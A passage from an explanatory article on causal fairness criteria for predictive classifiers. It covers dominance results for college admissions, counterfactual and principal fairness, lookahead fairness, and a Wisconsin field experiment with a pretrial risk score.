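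Evidence about policing and courts could resolve that, but more records of the same kind wouldn't. If police or judges treat black people more harshly for the same conduct, race affects criminal history. The partial identification paper introduces its method with a diagram that has an arrow from race to prior record, because judges may be biased. The graph it later uses for the COMPAS data doesn't include that arrow.

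## Does enforcing either criterion lead to better decisions?

An audit only measures a classifier, but a college or school that enforces a fairness criterion changes who gets a place or a tutor. The new decisions can be worse for the people the criterion is meant to protect, so Nilforoshan and colleagues judge causal fairness criteria by the decisions they produce.

### A test based on results

In their set-up, a college sees some features of each applicant, gives each one a probability of admission, and has room for a fixed share of them. Every decision-maker values admitting an applicant with features x at

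u(x) = P(Y¹ = 1 | X = x) + λ × (1 for the target group, 0 for others)

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The target group is underrepresented in higher education, and λ, which is zero or more, is the value a decision-maker puts on diversity. With λ = 0.25, a target-group applicant with a 60% chance of graduating counts for 0.85, and any other applicant with an 80% chance counts for 0.80. A decision-maker with λ = 0 would rank the second applicant higher.

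A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is an alternative, within the college's capacity, that all of these decision-makers strictly prefer, even though they may disagree about how much diversity matters.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to the target group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. With the simulation's constants, test scores average 60 in the better-off group and 51 in the target group.

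For each criterion, they calculated the policy that satisfied it and was best for a decision-maker with λ = 0.25. Each of these policies was strongly dominated, meaning another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it forced the college to admit every applicant with a 50% probability, whatever their score or race. Admitting the top-scoring half of each racial group would give the same racial mix and more graduates.

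Most of this generalises beyond the simulation. To avoid being dominated, a policy must admit everyone in each group whose chance of graduating is above a threshold, which can differ between groups. With two groups, the college sets two thresholds. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across the groups among applicants who would graduate, which ties one threshold to the other, and the number of places then fixes both. The criterion also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, which those thresholds would achieve only by coincidence.

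Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half. They prove similar results for counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions, and also for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem doesn't come from using counterfactuals. However, the theorem gives no minimum size for the loss, since a policy counts as dominated even if the alternative is only slightly better.

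### Why the college has to hold a lottery

A simpler example explains the lottery. Suppose a college's applicants score either high or low, and high scorers in group 0 have the highest chance of admission of anyone, 80%. Had they belonged to group 1, some would have scored high and others low. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance in group 1 to be 80% as well. Since no one's chance is above 80%, high and low scorers in group 1 must both have exactly that chance. Low scorers in group 0 would then have had an 80% chance in group 1 whatever they scored, so counterfactual fairness requires them to have an 80% chance now, which gives everyone the same chance of admission.

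The argument holds only if every applicant could have received any score had they belonged to the other group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could admit people by age but still couldn't use test scores.

Forbidding fewer routes doesn't necessarily help. Nilforoshan and colleagues also tried a path-specific criterion that allows the effect of race through academic preparation and blocks only the route from race through opportunities directly to the test score, which might reflect access to test coaching. The college still had to hold a lottery under this criterion.

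The result changes if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If each applicant would score 9 points more in group 0 than in group 1, the college could admit applicants above 60 in group 0 and above 51 in group 1. Changing an applicant's race would then change their score and their threshold by the same 9 points, so the decision would stay the same. The car insurer described earlier also relied on a uniform shift when it subtracted the effect of race on the colour of a car. The general theorem doesn't cover such models because it assumes that a person's features in one group don't fully determine their features in the other.

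Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. That is plausible, but Kusner and colleagues assumed a constant shift when they subtracted the average effects of race and sex from law students' grades. A college that adopts counterfactual fairness may therefore end up with a lottery or with a sensible pair of thresholds, depending on an assumption it can't test.

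### Counterfactual predictive parity

The general theorem doesn't cover counterfactual predictive parity. Nilforoshan and colleagues define this criterion to mean that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate if admitted. Because it imposes fewer conditions than the other criteria, a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated.

Their Proposition 2 identifies a common case where every policy that satisfies the criterion is strongly dominated. It assumes two groups whose members' chances of graduating follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Both distributions have the same concentration v > 2, and their means satisfy μ₀ > μ₁ > 1/v, where group 1 is the target group.

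Group 0 has better prospects on average, so with equal thresholds its rejected applicants would also have better prospects than those of group 1. To make the rejected applicants' prospects equal, the college has to set a lower threshold for group 0, so that it rejects only that group's weakest applicants. It might then admit someone from group 0 with a 50% chance of graduating and reject someone from group 1 with a 60% chance. Admitting the second applicant instead would increase both the expected number of graduates and diversity.

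The college with 50 places discussed earlier had a similar problem when it met the condition by giving every place to group 0.

Proposition 2 is about decisions, so it doesn't apply directly to the original version of counterfactual predictive parity, which is about predictions. A risk score can satisfy that version without making any decision worse, because decision-makers can still choose any threshold. A yes-or-no flag is more restrictive. Even if the score satisfies parity, flagging everyone above one threshold generally breaks it, because one group may have more people far above the threshold. Restoring parity then requires changing who gets a flag.

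### Whose preferences count

Dominance depends on which decision-makers the class includes. In the college example, all of them want admitted students to graduate, and none counts an applicant's chance of graduating elsewhere. Under the simulation's equations, an applicant with a preparation level of 0 has a 38% chance of a degree if rejected and 50% if admitted. At a preparation level of 3, the chances are 92% and 95%. The stated preferences favour the second applicant, although admission raises the first applicant's chance of a degree by four times as many percentage points.

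The theorem could also cover a class of decision-makers who all ranked applicants by how much they would gain. It requires them to agree on the ranking within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. If some members of a committee care about graduation rates and others about gains, the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover people who object to a policy because of how it treats applicants, whatever its results. Someone who believes that race should never change an applicant's chances could accept fewer graduates to uphold that principle. The dominance results show that such a person can't defend the criterion on the grounds that it produces more graduates or more diversity.

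Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to put the value of diversity directly into the objective and choose the best policy without a fairness constraint. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice because it requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people value.

### The student who loses her tutor

Coston and colleagues object to counterfactual fairness on different grounds. If the school treats the girl described earlier, who got less support than a boy would have, "counterfactually as if she had been male all along", it may conclude that she doesn't need a tutor. They argue that the school must give her one because of the earlier discrimination.

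Mishler and colleagues make the same objection about child welfare, arguing that call workers would be wrong to base decisions on the danger a child would have faced if the child had been of another race.

Suppose the invented school with classifiers 1 and 2 has 100 students in each group. Classifier 2, the counterfactually fair one, doesn't flag 20 students in group a who lack resources at home, and 14 of them would fail without a tutor. It flags 20 students in group b who have those resources, and only 2 of them would fail without a tutor.

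Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that the answer depends on what the flag is for. If it leads to punishment, a person shouldn't suffer for disadvantages that came with their race or sex. If it leads to help, the school can use a path-specific version that allows group membership to affect the flag through resources. Classifier 1 satisfies that version because it uses resources but not group membership. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a similar example from admissions, where a college might allow race to affect decisions directly, as affirmative action, while blocking its effect through biased tests.

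This answers the objection but weakens the criterion. In the invented school, resources are the only link between group membership and the flag, so once the school allows that link, the criterion forbids only the direct use of group membership.

### Looking ahead to later outcomes

Another reply is to compare what happens to people after the prediction. Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* that equal predictions can have unequal consequences. If a lender approves someone who will repay, counterfactual fairness requires that the lender would also have approved them had they belonged to another group. But they might then have been unable to repay, and the loan would have damaged their credit record.

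Their criterion requires a person's later status, such as ability to repay, to be the same as it would have been in the other group. A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how this differs from ordinary counterfactual fairness. Let status be

Y = U₁ + U₂ + A

where A is 1 in the better-off group and −1 in the other. People respond to a predictor by improving each background factor, and they improve it more if the prediction depends on it more strongly. Take someone whose factors are both 0.

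| Status | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 1 | −1 |
| After a counterfactually fair prediction, U₁ + U₂ | 3 | 1 |
| After a lookahead prediction | 3 | 3 |

The counterfactually fair predictor gives the person the same incentive in both groups, so each factor rises by 1 and the gap of 2 remains. Zuo and colleagues prove more generally that no counterfactually fair predictor can satisfy the lookahead criterion if status differs between the two groups at the start and people's responses depend only on their background factors and the prediction.

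The lookahead predictor in the table is

Ŷ = Y̌²/4 + 1.5Y̌

where Y̌ is the status the person would have in the other group. Because of the squared term, extra effort raises the prediction faster for people with a high Y̌, who in this example are those in the worse-off group. Each of their factors rises by 2, compared with 1 in the better-off group. The person also gets a higher prediction in the worse-off group (1.75 compared with −1.25), so the predictor fails ordinary counterfactual fairness.

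Zuo and colleagues tried the method on the law school data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Later gap in first-year grades |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, half strength | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, full strength | 0.529 | 0 |

The initial gap was tiny on a scale from −4 to 4, and no student responded to a prediction. Zuo and colleagues assumed that students would increase their knowledge in whatever way raised their predicted grade. Their guarantee of a zero gap also depends on a linear causal model. The method still partly answers Coston and colleagues, since it allows a disadvantaged student to get a more favourable prediction. But it relies on her own effort to close the gap, and if she lacks support at home, she may need a tutor more than an incentive to work harder.

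### Who gets help under counterfactual predictive parity

Mishler and colleagues criticise predictive parity because it doesn't limit who ends up receiving the decision. They care most about whether people with the same need get the same treatment:

D ⊥ A | Y⁰

Classifier 1 satisfies counterfactual predictive parity, so the students it flags are equally likely to fail without a tutor in both groups. But suppose teachers tutor exactly those students. In group a, 46 students would fail without a tutor, and 42 of them get one (91%). In group b, 22 would fail, and 14 get one (64%). A student who needs help is therefore much less likely to receive it in group b.

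If the flag led to detention instead, group a would have the stronger complaint. Of the people who wouldn't have the bad outcome if left alone, classifier 1 flags 33% in group a and 8% in group b.

Counterfactual equalized odds rules out both gaps in the flags. Mishler and colleagues show that it also equalises the decisions, provided that, among people with the same Y⁰, the other factors decision-makers consider are unrelated to the flag and the group. Any remaining gap should be small if teachers rely mainly on the flag, but the guarantee no longer holds if they regularly overrule it for one group. Mishler and colleagues present this as one reason to favour equalized odds and note that there is no consensus on how to measure fairness.

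Enforcing counterfactual equalized odds also has a drawback, because the method randomly changes some of an existing classifier's flags, with probabilities that depend on the flag and the group. At the invented school, one way to equalise the rates is to cancel about 22% of the flags in group a and flag about 20% of the unflagged students in group b.

| | Classifier 1 | After the random changes |
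|---|---|---|
| Flagged among those who would fail, group a | 91% | 71% |
| Flagged among those who would fail, group b | 64% | 71% |
| Flagged among those who would pass, group a | 33% | 26% |
| Flagged among those who would pass, group b | 8% | 26% |
| All flagged students, out of 200 | 80 | 82 |
| Flagged students who would fail | 56 | 48 |

The school now flags slightly more students but misses eight more who need a tutor. Mishler and colleagues recognise that exact equality might make a tool useless, so their method lets the designer choose how large a gap to tolerate.

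### When a fair score leaves a minority worse off

Mishler and colleagues argue that a school should use potential outcomes whichever criterion it prefers. In their simulated school district, described earlier, a new classifier flags, in both groups, 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so it satisfies equalized odds on observed outcomes.

The trouble is that some students in the records passed only because they had a tutor. The simulation assumes that the classifier can't tell them apart from students who would have passed anyway, so it flags just 10% of them. If tutoring rescues a share s of the students who would otherwise fail, the classifier flags this share of the minority students in need:

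0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 × s

Here 0.6 is the share of minority students in need who already had tutors. For majority students, it is 0.4.

| Share of students in need who get a tutor | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | 60% | 40% |
| After it, if tutoring rescues half | 59% | 66% |
| After it, if tutoring rescues everyone | 38% | 52% |

The last two rows assume that teachers tutor exactly the flagged students. When tutoring rescues more than about half of the students in need, the minority gets less help than before the district had a classifier, and the majority gets more. This happens because minority students had been getting more of the effective help, so the records understated their need more than the majority's.

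The simulation is close to a worst case, because few real classifiers would be so completely unable to recognise students whom tutoring had saved. Its result agrees with Coston and colleagues' simulation, in which equalising observed error rates created a gap in counterfactual error rates. Both results are reasons to replace Y with Y⁰, but they don't help a school choose between counterfactual predictive parity and counterfactual equalized odds.

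### Using both potential outcomes

In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) argue that Y⁰ isn't enough either. Two students may both fail without a tutor, but one would pass with a tutor and the other would still fail. A criterion that uses only Y⁰ treats them alike, although the decision changes the outcome only for the first.

Principal fairness requires people to have the same chance of the decision, whatever their group, if both of their potential outcomes are the same:

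D ⊥ A | Y⁰, Y¹

Imai and Jiang give the example of a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial. They divide defendants into four types, based on whether each defendant would commit a new crime if released and whether they would if detained.

| Type | Crime if released | Crime if detained | Number in group A | Number in group B | Detained, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |
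| Preventable | Yes | No | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness because the detention rate for each type is the same in both groups, but violates counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in group B (62%). The gap arises because the judge detains dangerous defendants more often, and group A has more of them. If nobody could commit a crime while detained, the two criteria would be equivalent.

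Principal fairness can also allow uncomfortable decisions. In the classroom whose tutor is only good at preparing boys, every flagged boy would pass with help, but no flagged girl would. The school could give the tutor only to boys and satisfy principal fairness, because no girl is of the same type as the boys who benefit. Most people would think the school should find a tutor who can teach girls. Nilforoshan and colleagues' dominance theorem also covers principal fairness, so enforcing this criterion can make everyone in their class of decision-makers worse off.

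Principal fairness doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, a background feature influences both group membership and detention, and the rule uses a stricter threshold for one group. The judge detains 36% of each type in both groups, so principal fairness holds, but 60% of people would be detained if everyone belonged to one group and 20% if everyone belonged to the other. Removing group membership from the rule makes it counterfactually fair but violates principal fairness, because the detention rates become 84% and 36%.

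Nobody can observe a person's type, but Imai and Jiang estimate how common each type is. To do this, they assume that detention never causes a crime, which rules out the backlash type, and that the records contain everything relevant to the judge's decision. If 40% of a group would commit a crime when released and 10% would when detained, then 10% are dangerous, 30% are preventable and 60% are safe.

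### Judges with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used principal fairness in a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. The judge received the scores and a bail recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the assignment was random.

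The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. Judges released the person on a signed promise to return in about three quarters of them and required cash bail in the rest. Giving judges the scores had little overall effect on these decisions.

To study racial fairness, Imai and colleagues compared white and non-white men of the same estimated risk type. They left out women because the data included too few to divide by race. The scores had no statistically significant effect on the racial difference in the use of cash bail. This means only that the researchers did not detect a change in the difference, which could have been large or small without the scores.

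The results for sex were less reassuring. Even without the scores, the judge seemed more likely to require cash bail from men than from women of the same risk type, and the scores appeared to widen that gap. The effect was clearest for the risk of violent crime, but only 109 cases led to a new violent crime and only 400 involved women. The comparison also depends on estimated risk types. The judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family ties, which the researchers' data didn't include. Allowing for such hidden information changed the main results little but made the estimates for women much less certain.

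The experiment didn't test a score adjusted to satisfy a fairness criterion, but it does show that a judge can decide much the same way with or without a score. In that case, making the score satisfy counterfactual predictive parity, counterfactual fairness or any other criterion will do little to change who has to pay bail.
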